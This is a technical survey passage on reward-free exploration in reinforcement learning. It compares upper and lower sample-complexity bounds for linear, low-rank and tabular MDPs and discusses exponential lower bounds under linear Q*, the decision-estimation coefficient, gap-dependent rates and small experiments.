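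Suppose there are d dials, and the right settings together raise the probability by ε/H, which is worth about ε over an episode. A single dial turned all the way then adds only ε/(H√d), and detecting that increase takes dH²/ε² episodes. The robot can't skip any of the d dials even if it knows the reward, so the total is d²H²/ε² episodes.

The argument depends on the robot having many settings to choose from. With only A settings, it could test them all directly in about AH²/ε² episodes, which is fewer than d²H²/ε² when A is below d². The constant in the printed proof is also tiny, about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

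### What remains of the gap in H

Hu, Chen and Huang (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*, improved both bounds. They raised the lower bound to d²H³/ε², again for one known reward. Their proof starts with an environment constructed by Zhou and colleagues, in which every algorithm's total shortfall over K episodes is at least about dH√(HK). If a learner could find an ε-optimal policy in K episodes, following that policy for several times K more episodes would add a shortfall of only about Kε. This added shortfall must be at least of order dH√(HK), so K must be at least of order d²H³/ε².

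LSVI-RFE lowered the upper bound for exploration without a reward to d²H⁴/ε². Its exploration reward is the same size as the bonus, whereas Wang and colleagues divide the bonus by H. It also gives less weight in the least-squares fit to observations with a high estimated variance. The bonus is larger during exploration, where β is about d√H, than during planning, where β is about √(dH). The average exploration value is at most about √(d³H⁴/K). Because the planning bonus is smaller by a factor of √d, the shortfall is at most about √(d²H⁴/K).

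The theorem has no burn-in term, but the rate seems to hold only for small ε. The proof assumes that the agent rarely takes an action whose uncertainty (√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with the weights included) is above 1/d³, but the usual argument only bounds the number of such cases at each step by about d⁷. With 100 features, that is 10¹⁴, far more than the 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes in the theorem's bound at H = 20 and ε = 0.2.

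The wider exploration bonus also resembles a technique that the same researchers had used for single-reward learning in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) and later replaced because of a problem with it. The problem may not carry over to LSVI-RFE, where the bonus connects exploration with planning instead of acting within each episode, but the bound still deserves some caution.

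*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for single-reward learning with a total shortfall of at most d√(H³K). Picking one of its policies at random converts this bound to about d²H³/ε² episodes, though with a poor dependence on δ. This episode count matches the lower bound of Hu and colleagues. If Hu and colleagues' upper bound is also right, the price in linear MDPs is at most of order H.

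Hu and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis could remove the last factor of H. The obstacle is again the unknown variance of the future reward. They suggest that an argument similar to the one RF-Express uses to avoid this problem in the tabular setting might work here. No better bound for linear MDPs seems to have appeared by October 2026. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), an overview, describes a method that needs d²H⁵/ε² episodes but collects them in only H batches, which is useful when the exploration policy is hard to change often.

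The next table gives the leading terms for an environment with 100 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, without constants and logarithms.

| Task | Bound | Rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every linear reward | Upper, Wang and colleagues | d³H⁶/ε² | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Every linear reward | Upper, Wagenmaker and colleagues | d²H⁵/ε² | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Every linear reward | Upper, Hu and colleagues | d²H⁴/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
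| One known reward | Upper, He and colleagues | d²H³/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| One known reward | Lower, Hu and colleagues | d²H³/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| One known reward | Lower, Wagenmaker and colleagues | d²H²/ε² | 1 × 10⁸ |

The burn-in term adds 3 × 10¹⁷ episodes to the bound from Wagenmaker and colleagues, making it higher at this ε than the older bound from Wang and colleagues. The Wagenmaker bound is lower only when ε is below about 0.001. For any accuracy people are likely to want, the proven bounds for every linear reward and for one reward are still far apart.

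### How this fits with the factor of S in tables

Every tabular MDP is also a linear MDP with d = SA. It may therefore seem contradictory that preparing for every reward takes S times as much exploration as preparing for one in tabular MDPs, but close to the same amount in linear MDPs.

For the thousand-location building, d is 10,000, and the linear rate of d²H³/ε² is 2 × 10¹³ episodes. That is ten times what RF-Express needs to prepare for every reward in a table of this size, and ten thousand times the single-reward rate. But d²H³/ε² is a lower bound for the hardest environment with 10,000 features, such as a door with 10,000 dials. The building is much easier because the robot has only ten actions in each state and can test each one separately.

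The gap between preparing for one reward and preparing for every reward disappears because going from tabular MDPs to all linear MDPs with the same d makes the worst case harder for both tasks, but much more so for one reward. Leaving out powers of H, the exploration needed for one reward rises from SA/ε² to S²A²/ε², a factor of SA. The exploration needed for every reward rises from S²A/ε² to the same S²A²/ε², a factor of only A.

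"No harder" in the title of Wagenmaker and colleagues' paper therefore compares the worst case for preparing for one reward with the worst case for preparing for every reward. Knowing the reward can still help a great deal in a particular linear environment. Suppose a tower has ten wings with ten features each, and a robot chooses a wing at the start of every episode. Learning one wing takes up to about 10²H³/ε² episodes, and learning all ten takes ten times as many. A robot that knows which wing contains the reward can explore only that wing. The total for all ten wings is still a tenth of the worst case for 100 features.

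### Known models in unknown proportions

In a linear mixture MDP, the agent knows d possible models of the environment, and the true transition probabilities are a weighted combination of them. The robot would know how each dispatching program behaves, but not how often the tower uses each one. Only the d weights at each step are unknown, so the guarantee can cover every reward, linear or not.

*Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021) gives an upper bound for every reward with a leading term of (d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε². When d is at least H and ε is at most H/√d, this reduces to d²H³/ε². Hu and colleagues use an environment from Zhou and colleagues that is a linear mixture MDP, so Hu and colleagues' argument shows that even one known reward requires d²H³/ε² episodes. The two bounds match in this range, including their powers of H, so the extra exploration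 disappears completely. However, Hu and colleagues list the method as computationally inefficient.

If transitions don't change with the step and an episode's total reward is at most 1, the dependence on H disappears too. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds of d²/ε² for this case. The lower bound is for agents that must prepare for every reward, so it doesn't by itself determine how much more exploration they need than agents preparing for one reward.

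### Features the agent has to learn

Linear MDPs require someone to supply the right features. In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities have the same linear form, but the features are unknown and the agent has to learn them. FLAMBE, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns them by fitting a model of the transitions. MOFFLE, which Modi and colleagues proposed in 2021, learns them without such a model.

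*Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) presents the first lower bound for exploring low-rank MDPs without a reward. The bound contains a factor of A that the upper bounds for linear MDPs don't have, because the agent doesn't know the actions' features and has to try the actions to discover them. This extra exploration is separate from the exploration needed because the reward is unknown.

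The tabular results show that a learner with one known reward can't avoid the factor of A either. Every tabular MDP with S states is a low-rank MDP with d = S, and the unknown features of an action are its transition probabilities. The single-reward lower bound of SAH³/ε² therefore becomes dAH³/ε², and the bound Ridel and Cohen proved for every reward becomes d²AH³/ε².

The factor of d between these two bounds isn't necessarily the extra exploration needed to prepare for every reward, because both bounds come from tabular MDPs. Another low-rank MDP might require just as much exploration for a single reward, as the door with the dials does when the features are known. There seems to be no single-reward bound that matches d²AH³/ε², so it remains open whether preparing for every reward takes more exploration than preparing for one when the agent has to learn its own features.

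## When is reward-free learning exponentially harder?

Linear and low-rank MDPs both require the transition probabilities to be linear in some set of features. An engineer's features may not meet this requirement. For example, features from a network trained to predict how much reward an agent can earn may be good enough for that prediction without describing where each action leads. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with such features can need exponentially many episodes to explore without a reward, even in environments where learning with the reward is easy.

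### Features that fit one reward

The optimal action-value Q*_h(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s at step h and acts optimally afterwards. It is the sum of the immediate reward and the best attainable future reward:

Q*_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) · max_b Q*_{h+1}(s′, b).

Under the linear Q* assumption, each step h has a weight vector θ_h such that Q*_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h for every state and action. Every linear MDP satisfies this assumption. But linear Q* only requires the sum of the reward and the expected optimal value of the next state to be linear in φ, and neither has to be linear by itself.

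Suppose a robot chooses between two doors and has a single feature, which is 0.5 for the left door and 1 for the right. The left door gives no reward itself but leads to a room where the robot can collect 0.3. The right door gives a reward of 0.6, and nothing follows it. The best totals are therefore 0.3 and 0.6. Both equal the feature times a weight of 0.6, so linear Q* holds. If the reward in the room rises to 0.5, the best totals become 0.5 and 0.6. No single weight fits both, so linear Q* fails even though the doors still lead to the same places.

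Linear Q* is an assumption about the reward and the transitions together, so an agent that has not seen the reward can't use it to infer the transitions.

### A prize at the end of one route

Wang and colleagues construct an environment with two actions and no randomness. The robot starts each episode by going left or right at each of H − 2 forks, so there are 2^(H−2) possible routes. One leads to a hidden room and all the others lead to a dead end. The hidden room has two doors, one to a treasury and one to another dead end. In the treasury, the robot can collect a reward of 0.5 at the last step. The robot has a map of the forks, but it doesn't know which route leads to the hidden room or which door leads to the treasury.

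Each choice at a fork has a feature vector of length 1. The vectors for any two choices at the same step are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −0.01 and 0.01. In d dimensions, only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with d. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and it lets a number of features polynomial in H describe exponentially many routes. With 60 steps, a standard version of the lemma gives about 3.2 million features for 2.9 × 10¹⁷ routes. (With 20 steps, it gives more features than routes, so the construction is only informative for longer episodes.)

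The weights at each fork are half the feature vector of the right choice, so that choice has a value of 0.5 and every other choice has a value of at most 0.005. Wang and colleagues attach tiny rewards and penalties to the wrong choices to produce these values. The two doors in the hidden room have exactly perpendicular features, so the values are linear whichever door is right. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the agent can't infer the right door from it.

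The theorem states that, for a certain class of deterministic environments with linear Q* and d polynomial in H, any reward-free agent needs Ω(2^H) exploration episodes to find a 0.1-optimal policy with probability at least 0.9.

A 0.1-optimal policy has to reach the treasury, since leaving the right route at any point costs almost the whole 0.5. During exploration, each episode tests one route. The features are the same wherever the hidden room is, and all the wrong routes look alike, so a failed attempt only rules out the route the robot took. If the location is random, the robot finds the room within N episodes with probability at most N/2^(H−2). Otherwise it has to guess the door when the reward arrives, and it guesses correctly half the time. Its probability of success is therefore at most

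½ + ½ · N/2^(H−2).

The robot must try 80% of the routes to reach 0.9. With 60 steps, that takes 2.3 × 10¹⁷ episodes, or about seven million years at a thousand episodes a second. Choosing routes at random doesn't help, because a randomised agent is a mixture of deterministic ones and the bound holds for each.

### What the reward gives away

An agent that receives the reward function before exploring needs only one episode. At the last fork, every wrong choice leads to a dead end, so the immediate reward for that choice is also its total value, φ(s, a) · θ. The agent can pick d wrong choices with linearly independent features, look up their rewards and solve for θ. The right choice is the one whose feature vector is 2θ. The agent follows the map there and tries one of the two doors. If it leads to a dead end, the other door leads to the treasury.

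A reward-free agent can do the same calculation after exploration and locate the hidden room exactly, but by then it can no longer go there to try the doors.

Exploration takes exponentially longer because the agent doesn't see the reward function in advance, not because it has to prepare for many rewards. Once the location of the hidden room is fixed, the construction uses only one reward function. There are 2^(H−2) possible reward functions over all locations, but the logarithm of that number is only about 40 with 60 steps.

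The manager could have written this reward only if he already knew where the hidden room was. This follows from requiring Q* to be linear, because a reward written without regard to the transitions would seldom produce linear values. The example is artificial, but it shows that linear Q* is too weak an assumption to guarantee efficient exploration. In the worst case, the features barely reduce the exploration needed, since an agent could ignore them and try all 2^(H−2) routes.

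### Three exponential gaps

One of three comparisons that Wang and colleagues draw from this result is between learning with and without the reward. For deterministic environments with linear Q*, Wen and Van Roy's 2013 algorithm learns a good policy for a single reward from polynomially many episodes, even if it sees the reward only as it explores. Learning without the reward takes exponentially many episodes in these environments.

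In a linear MDP, where the features describe the environment's transitions and not only values, polynomially many episodes are enough to prepare for every linear reward. The tree of forks is generally not a linear MDP when it has more routes than features. For its transitions to be linear, one set of weights would have to map the features of the right choice at the last fork to exactly 1, the probability of reaching the hidden room, and the features of every other choice to exactly 0. Using the right choice's own feature vector as the weights gives 1 for that choice but up to 0.01 for the others. The tiny rewards compensate for these errors in the values, but the transitions remain nonlinear. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward-free learning may require features that encode a model of the environment. Features fitted to the values under one objective may lack the information about transitions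 that other objectives require.

A simulator lets the agent sample any state and action at will. This doesn't improve the single-reward rate in tabular environments, but in deterministic environments with linear Q* it reduces reward-free exploration to dH queries. For each step, the agent picks d state-action pairs whose features span those of all the others and queries their next states. Once it has the reward, it works backwards from the last step. It adds each pair's reward to the best value at the next state to get that pair's exact value, then uses linearity to calculate the values of all other pairs. In the tree, the agent can query the doors of the hidden room without knowing how to reach it. With 60 steps and 3.2 million features, it needs about 190 million queries instead of 2.3 × 10¹⁷ episodes.

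### One known reward can be just as hard

When Wang and colleagues published their result in June 2020, nobody knew whether linear Q* was enough for efficient single-reward learning in environments with randomness. A few months later, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that it is not, in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. Even with a simulator, a learner may need at least min(e^(cd), c·2^H) queries for some constant c > 0.

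In their construction, every state has exponentially many actions with nearly perpendicular features, and the unknown weights equal the features of one of them. The best action's advantage shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step, so it is exponentially small at the last step. The transitions are deterministic, but the reward at the last step is random, so detecting such a small advantage takes exponentially many trials. Wen and Van Roy's algorithm avoids this problem only because it assumes that rewards are deterministic too. Weisz and colleagues also show that least-squares planning needs at most about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² queries, so short episodes are easier.

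This argument relies on tiny differences between actions. A larger gap helps if the learner has a simulator: polynomial learning is then possible when the best action is always clearly better than the second best. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) prove in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that such a gap isn't enough without a simulator. In their environment the gap is at least 1/24 in every state, yet even a learner that sees its rewards needs 2^(c·min(d, H)) episodes.

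Their environment works like a game with a huge number of buttons, one of which is best in every state. Pressing any other button ends the game with probability at least one half and reveals nothing about which button is best. The agent can find the best button only by pressing it by chance or by surviving until the last step. With 20 steps, the probability of surviving on the other buttons is at most one in 524,288. With d features, there can be about e^(d/288) buttons, so roughly 4,000 features are enough for a million buttons. A simulator removes the difficulty because it lets the agent start at the last step.

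So knowing the reward makes an exponential difference in deterministic environments, but in general the problem can be exponentially hard even when the reward is known. Wang, Wang and Kakade identify two other conditions, either of which makes single-reward learning polynomial when there is a clear gap between actions. The first is that a policy's shortfall is not concentrated in a few rarely visited states. The second is that the features policies encounter do not have very heavy-tailed distributions.

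The two lower bounds for single-reward learning require exponentially many actions, while the reward-free tree has only two actions. Wang, Wang and Kakade left open whether single-reward learning is still hard with few actions, and Weisz, Szepesvári and György later published a lower bound for that case.

### Ruling out wrong predictions

Linear Q* is too weak, but linear transitions are not the only alternative. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, propose an algorithm called RFOLIVE that works with a general class of candidate value functions, linear or not. It makes three assumptions:

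- Realizability means that, for every reward the agent may receive, the class contains the true best attainable future reward after each action.
- Completeness means that the class remains closed under planning. If one takes any candidate for step h + 1, with or without a reward added, and calculates the average value of acting on it after each action at step h, the result must also be in the class. Differences between candidates must have a similar property.
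- A low Bellman–Eluder dimension limits how often the agent can be surprised. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each one can expose an error that all the earlier ones missed.

During exploration, the agent pretends that every reward is zero. The candidates in this phase are differences between two functions in the class. Every policy's true value is zero, so any candidate that predicts a positive total must be wrong. The agent picks the candidate with the highest predicted total and follows that candidate's policy. Suppose the candidate assigns a value of 3 to opening the storeroom door and a value of 1 to being in the storeroom. With zero reward the two values should be equal, so visits to the storeroom expose the error. The agent records many transitions at that step and discards every candidate that is noticeably inconsistent with them on average.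 It stops when no remaining candidate predicts a noticeable total.

When the real reward arrives, the agent adds it to each function in the original class and tests the results on the same records. It discards the inconsistent functions and uses the remaining one with the highest predicted total. The proof shows that this test eliminates every seriously wrong function. For any such function, some difference has the same error and predicts a large total under zero reward. The agent must have discarded that difference during exploration, and the records that ruled it out also rule out the wrong function.

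The number of episodes is at most of order

(H⁷d_F + H⁵d_R) · D² · log(1/δ)/ε²,

where D is the Bellman–Eluder dimension and d_F and d_R measure the logarithms of the sizes of the value and reward classes. In a linear MDP this becomes d³H⁸/ε², compared with d²H⁵/ε² for Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm. RFOLIVE also has no efficient way to search a large class of candidates, so the theorem limits the data it needs but not the computation.

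RFOLIVE's main advantage is that it doesn't have to reach every part of the environment. MOFFLE, the earlier algorithm for low-rank MDPs with unknown features, assumes reachability, which means roughly that some policy can reach every direction in the feature space with probability at least η. Its bound grows as A¹⁴ and contains the factor 1/min(ε²η, η⁵). A vault that the robot can enter only once in ten million episodes could make η⁵ as small as 10⁻³⁵. For known features, an algorithm by Zanette and colleagues makes a similar assumption called explorability. Researchers had suspected that reward-free learning without a model needed such conditions. RFOLIVE needs neither assumption, and its bound for low-rank MDPs grows only in proportion to A.

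Chen, Modi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always succeed with a number of episodes polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and the logarithms of |Φ|, the number of rewards and 1/δ if the agent knows only that the right features are on a finite list Φ, even when linear functions of those features satisfy completeness. This holds even if there is only one reward and the agent knows it in advance, has a simulator and can reach every part of the environment. The difficulty therefore comes from the unknown features rather than the hidden reward.

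When the Bellman–Eluder dimension is low, a single-reward learner needs only realizability, but a reward-free learner may also need completeness. Chen, Modi and colleagues give an example in which RFOLIVE fails without completeness. They conjecture that realizability alone is not enough for any reward-free algorithm, but leave the question open.

### How much an episode can reveal

*Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (Chen, Mei and Bai, 2022) gives a general criterion for when efficient reward-free learning is possible. The paper assumes the agent has a list of possible models of the environment, one of which is correct. The criterion extends the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for single-reward learning.

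The coefficient is the result of a game. The agent has a current guess about the environment and chooses which policies to follow, possibly at random. An opponent then picks the true model from the list. The agent's loss is

shortfall − γ · information.

The shortfall is how far the agent's policies fall below the optimum in the true model. The information is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much episodes differ between the true model and the guess. The number γ sets the weight given to information. The DEC is the agent's loss when it plays as well as possible against the worst model, starting from the worst guess. If the DEC is small, any policies that could perform badly will also produce data that correct the guess.

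For single-reward learning, Chen, Mei and Bai's algorithm has an average shortfall over T episodes of at most

DEC(γ) + 10γ · log(number of models/δ)/T.

A larger γ reduces the DEC but increases the second term, so learning is fast only if a moderate γ makes the DEC small.

In reward-free learning, the policies that gather information are separate from the one the agent finally uses. Chen, Mei and Bai define a reward-free DEC and prove that a small value is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning, as long as the class of models is not too large.

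The tree of forks shows how the criterion works. Suppose the agent's guess is that every route leads to a dead end. However it explores, there is some route that it takes with probability at most 1/2^(H−2). If the hidden room is at the end of that route, an episode differs from the guess with at most that probability, so the information is at most 2/2^(H−2). When the reward arrives, the agent has to guess the door, which gives an average shortfall of 0.25. Its loss is then at least

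0.25 − 2γ/2^(H−2).

With 60 steps, this stays above 1/8 until γ reaches 1.8 × 10¹⁶. An agent that sees the reward first can take the right route in every episode, so each episode is informative and a γ below 1 is enough.

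## Is the price as high in environments that are not worst cases?

The tree of forks is an artificial environment, and so is the building used to establish the factor of S in tabular MDPs. In that building, every lift can go to any of 256 floors with almost equal probability, and each of the 128 halls has lifts that the robot must learn about separately. Few real actions have so many likely outcomes. For example, a robot that tries a door usually ends up on one side or the other.

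### How many places an action can lead to

Let B be the largest number of next states that any action can have. In the lobby with the lifts, the record overstated the probability of the worst set of floors by about 0.4 · √(S/n) after n trips. If a lift can stop at only B floors, only B errors add up, and the overstatement is about 0.4 · √(B/n). With 10 possible floors instead of 1,000, the robot needs a hundredth as many trips for the same accuracy.

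The same reasoning works for whole episodes. The bound for RF-UCRL contains S twice, once in the number of state-action pairs and once in β, which sets the width of the confidence intervals. Kaufmann and colleagues obtain β from an inequality for estimating a distribution over m outcomes:

β = ln(2SAH/δ) + (m − 1) · ln(e(1 + n/(m − 1))).

They set m to S. But only outcomes that can occur matter for the inequality, so an agent that knows B can use m = B, even if it doesn't know which next states are possible. In the thousand-location building, with δ = 0.01 and 10,000 visits, β is about 3,400 for m = 1,000 and 45 for m = 4. The rest of the proof doesn't change, and the number of episodes falls roughly in proportion to β. This result is derived from their proof, but they don't state it as a theorem.

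RF-Express has a similar β, so the same substitution should change its bound to

(SAH³/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + B).

The next table applies this formula to the building at ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, without constants or other logarithms.

| Possible next states per action, B | Episodes for every reward | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 × 10¹² | 218 |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 23 |
| 10 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 |

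Preparing for a single reward takes 9 × 10⁹ episodes in every row. This number doesn't fall as B falls because the hardest known environment for one reward, the tree of corridors, already has at most two outcomes for each action.

A factor of about B is also unavoidable in the worst case. We can show this by keeping the halls of the lower-bound construction and letting all their lifts go to the same B floors. The logarithm of the number of possible patterns is then proportional to B instead of S, and the rest of the argument carries over, as long as B is large enough to allow enough patterns.

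How evenly an action spreads the agent across possible next states also matters. Suppose a lift goes to one floor 99% of the time and otherwise to one of 999 others, all equally likely. The typical errors in the estimated probabilities of all the floors add up to no more than they would for a lift with about 11 equally likely floors. RF-UCRL and RF-Express use the same β for both lifts, so an agent would need a different confidence interval to benefit from this.

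### When nothing is random

If B = 1, each action always has the same result in a given state at a given step. An agent that knows this has to try each combination of state, action and step only once. In every episode, it can follow transitions it already knows to a state where it hasn't tried every action, and try a new one. Each episode therefore covers at least one new combination, so SAH episodes (200,000 in the building) are enough. The agent can then compute an exactly optimal policy for any reward, and the number of episodes doesn't depend on ε or δ.

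Knowing the reward saves at most a constant factor here in the worst case. Suppose only one lift in one hall leads to a treasury, and only if the robot leaves the entrance at the right step. There are on the order of SAH combinations of step, hall and lift, and each episode tests one. A robot that knows the reward is in the treasury still has to try most of the combinations to find the right one reliably.

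The tree of forks is also deterministic, but exploring it takes exponentially many episodes. This is consistent with SAH's bound because the tree has exponentially many states.

The agent has to know in advance that nothing is random. Otherwise, it learns little about how often a door sticks from opening it once.

### How easily the agent can reach each place

B determines how much data the agent needs about each action. The number of episodes also depends on how easily the agent can reach the states where it has to collect the data. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a quantity called the coverage cost. The agent receives a quota c_h(s, a) for each state, action and step, and must collect at least that many visits. The coverage cost is

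φ*(c) = min over policies of max over s, a, h of c_h(s, a)/ρ_h(s, a),

where ρ_h(s, a) is the policy's occupancy of state s and action a at step h. Collecting c visits to a place that the policy reaches with probability ρ takes about c/ρ episodes, and the agent has to continue until it has filled the slowest quota. Any algorithm that fills all quotas with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)φ*(c) episodes on average, even if it knows the transition probabilities.

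Suppose a robot can go east, which always takes it to an office, or west, which takes it to an archive one time in ten and otherwise back to the lobby. To visit the office and the archive 100 times each, it needs 1,100 episodes, 1,000 of them going west. If the required number of visits is instead proportional to how reachable each room is, the office still needs 100 visits but the archive needs only ten. The robot can then finish in 200 episodes, going each way half the time.

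Proportional quotas are enough to prepare for every reward, because a room that is hard to reach can add little to the value of any policy. Al-Marjani and colleagues first estimate how reachable each state is and then double the quotas from round to round until the value estimates are accurate enough. Within a round, an opponent keeps moving an artificial reward towards the places that the agent has visited least, and the agent learns to collect it. With C for the coverage cost when each quota equals the state's highest probability of being reached, the number of episodes is at most of order

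(H³ log(1/δ) + SH⁴) · C/ε² + S³A²H⁵ · (log(1/δ) + S)/ε.

C excludes states that no policy reaches with probability at least ε/(32SH²), and it lies between A and SAH. In the worst-case rate, one factor of S comes from the number of states to cover, and the other from the number of possible next states whose probabilities must be estimated. A small C reduces the first factor, and a small B reduces the second.

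C takes its lowest value, A, when actions don't affect where the agent goes. Suppose a shuttle carries the robot around the building at random, whatever the robot does. Picking actions at random then covers everything as well as possible, and C is 10, compared with up to 200,000 in other buildings. At ε = 0.2, the leading term falls to 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes, compared with 2 × 10¹² for RF-Express. But the burn-in term is 1.6 × 10²¹ episodes, so this bound is lower than RF-Express's only when ε is below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

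Even the leading term is far more exploration than this environment requires. A robot that can't influence where it goes should always take the action with the highest immediate reward. It can look this up in the reward function, so it doesn't need to explore.

In another family of examples, every action can lead to any state with at least some minimum probability, and no next state has a probability above S^(α−1) for some α below 1. C is then at most S^α · AH. With 1,000 states and α = ½, no next state has a probability above 3.2%, and C is at most about 6,300. B is as large as possible in these environments, so an environment can be easy to cover and still require the agent to estimate many probabilities.

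An agent may be able to prepare for every reward without filling the quotas, so the lower bound for filling them doesn't show how much exploration that preparation requires. Al-Marjani and colleagues noted in 2023 that lower bounds for learning in particular environments were missing. Without such a lower bound, an upper bound can show that a particular environment is easy to explore, but not how much more exploration it takes there to prepare for every reward than for one.

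### When some actions are clearly better

*Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2021) studies rewards under which no suboptimal action is nearly as good as the best one. The gap of an action is the reward the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the three-step building with two office doors, the side door has a gap of 0.11 at step 1 and 0.1 at step 2. Let ρ now be a number no larger than any nonzero gap under any reward the agent may receive. The agent has to know ρ before it explores.

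For environments with fixed transitions and a hidden reward chosen independently of the record, their algorithm needs at most on the order of

H³SA/(ρε) + H⁴S²A/ε

episodes. For a reward chosen after looking at the record, both terms grow by a factor of S. The gap therefore improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but the upper bounds still differ by a factor of S.

The algorithm adds a bonus for taking unfamiliar actions, and it sets the main part of this bonus to zero once that part falls below ρ/(2H), which happens after about H⁴/ρ² visits, up to logarithms. By then the agent can tell a good action from a bad one and can explore elsewhere.

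More accuracy still requires more episodes because some important states may be hard to reach. Suppose a storeroom has several levers, the right one gives 0.4 more reward than any other, and the robot gets into the storeroom once in 40 episodes. Pulling the wrong lever loses 0.01 reward per episode on average, so the robot has to find the right one if ε is below 0.01. With 20 steps per episode, telling the levers apart takes on the order of (20/0.4)² = 2,500 visits, or 100,000 episodes. If ε is halved, the robot also has to find the right lever in a storeroom it reaches only once in 80 episodes, but the number of visits needed there is the same. The number of episodes therefore doubles instead of quadrupling.

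Wu and colleagues use environments like this to prove a lower bound of H²SA/(ρε) episodes. Their construction fixes the reward function and varies only the transitions, so the bound seems to apply also to an agent that knows the reward. With a simulator, the agent could go straight to the storeroom, and about 2H⁴SA/ρ² samples, times a logarithm, would be enough to find an exactly optimal policy.

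Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that prepares for Go without knowing whether games will be scored under Chinese, Japanese or Korean rules. If the opponent is nearly deterministic, a bad move turns a win into a loss, so the gap is close to 1 under each set of rules. A guarantee for every possible reward can't rely on such a gap. If an engineer gradually shifts the reward from the office to the storeroom, at some point the two destinations are almost equally good and the gap is close to zero. Choosing the wrong destination then loses little reward. They show that an agent that assumes too large a value of ρ loses at most an extra Hρ.

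The bound's second term makes it less useful in larger environments. In the thousand-location building with fixed transitions, even with a large gap, the bound falls below the worst-case rate only when ε is less than about 2.5 millionths, both for a single hidden reward and for every reward.

### What a known reward lets the agent skip

The factor of S compares the hardest environment when preparing for every reward with the hardest environment when preparing for one. It doesn't limit how much knowing the reward can help in a particular environment.

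Suppose the robot starts in the lobby and knows that it earns 1 for every step it spends there. If it stays there for about 460 episodes and nothing ever moves it out, it can be 99% sure that staying is worth at least 19.8. No policy can be worth more than 20, so the robot can stop exploring. If the rest of the building is as hard to learn about as the lower-bound construction, preparing for every reward takes on the order of 2 × 10¹² episodes, about four billion times as many.

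A less extreme case is a tabular version of the tower with ten wings, where the robot chooses one wing per episode. Each wing now has 100 locations, and each action has up to four possible next states. A robot that knows which wing contains the reward can again ignore the other nine. To prepare for every reward, it has to explore about ten times as many locations and, at δ = 0.01, needs nearly twice as much data about each action. It therefore needs about 19 times as much exploration in total, although comparing worst cases with B = 4 would give a ratio of only about 1.9.

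The robot can sometimes skip places even if the reward doesn't rule them out at once. Al-Marjani and colleagues propose a single-reward algorithm called PRINCIPLE, which gradually stops considering policies that are clearly worse than the best one. Let Δ(π) be the amount by which policy π falls short of the optimum. The quota for each state, action and step is proportional to the largest value, over all policies, of

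P_h^π(s, a)/max(ε, Δ(π))².

Suppose every trip to the west wing loses 5 units of reward. At ε = 0.2, a policy can go there in at most one episode in 25 before its average loss exceeds ε. The quota for the west wing therefore falls to about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if trips there lost nothing. A reward-free agent can't reduce the quota this way, because a later reward may make the west wing the best place to go.

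Under the theorem for PRINCIPLE, the agent can't skip a place altogether, because the algorithm begins by taking every action at least once in every reachable state. If the robot can enter a vault in the building only once in ten million episodes and has ten actions to try there, trying them all takes on the order of 100 million episodes, even if the reward makes the vault irrelevant.

### Experiments

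Kaufmann and colleagues compared RF-UCRL with their single-reward algorithm, BPI-UCRL, in a corridor of 31 states, and BPI-UCRL needed far fewer episodes. They ran each algorithm 48 times with δ = 0.1 and recorded when it met its stopping rule. The runs lasted up to five million episodes with RF-UCRL and up to 50,000 with BPI-UCRL, at 20 steps per episode. They show the results only in graphs and don't state a ratio.

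The worst-case bounds for the two algorithms differ only by a constant factor of about 2. BPI-UCRL's advantage came at least partly from exploring mainly the half of the corridor that contained the reward. It did not come from estimating fewer probabilities, because both algorithms used the same β. They set β as if each action could lead to any of the 31 states, although the robot can only move one place left or right. After 1,000 visits, β is about 146 with m = 31 and 18 with m = 2, so using m = 2 should reduce the exploration RF-UCRL needs to about an eighth.

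The same pattern appeared in a 21-by-21 grid with a reward in one cell. The agent had four actions, each with a 5% chance of moving it in the wrong direction. Over 30,000 transitions, RF-UCRL steered the agent toward less visited cells, while BPI-UCRL kept it mostly near the reward. In these tests, RF-UCRL ran without the cap on its error bound because this worked better in practice.

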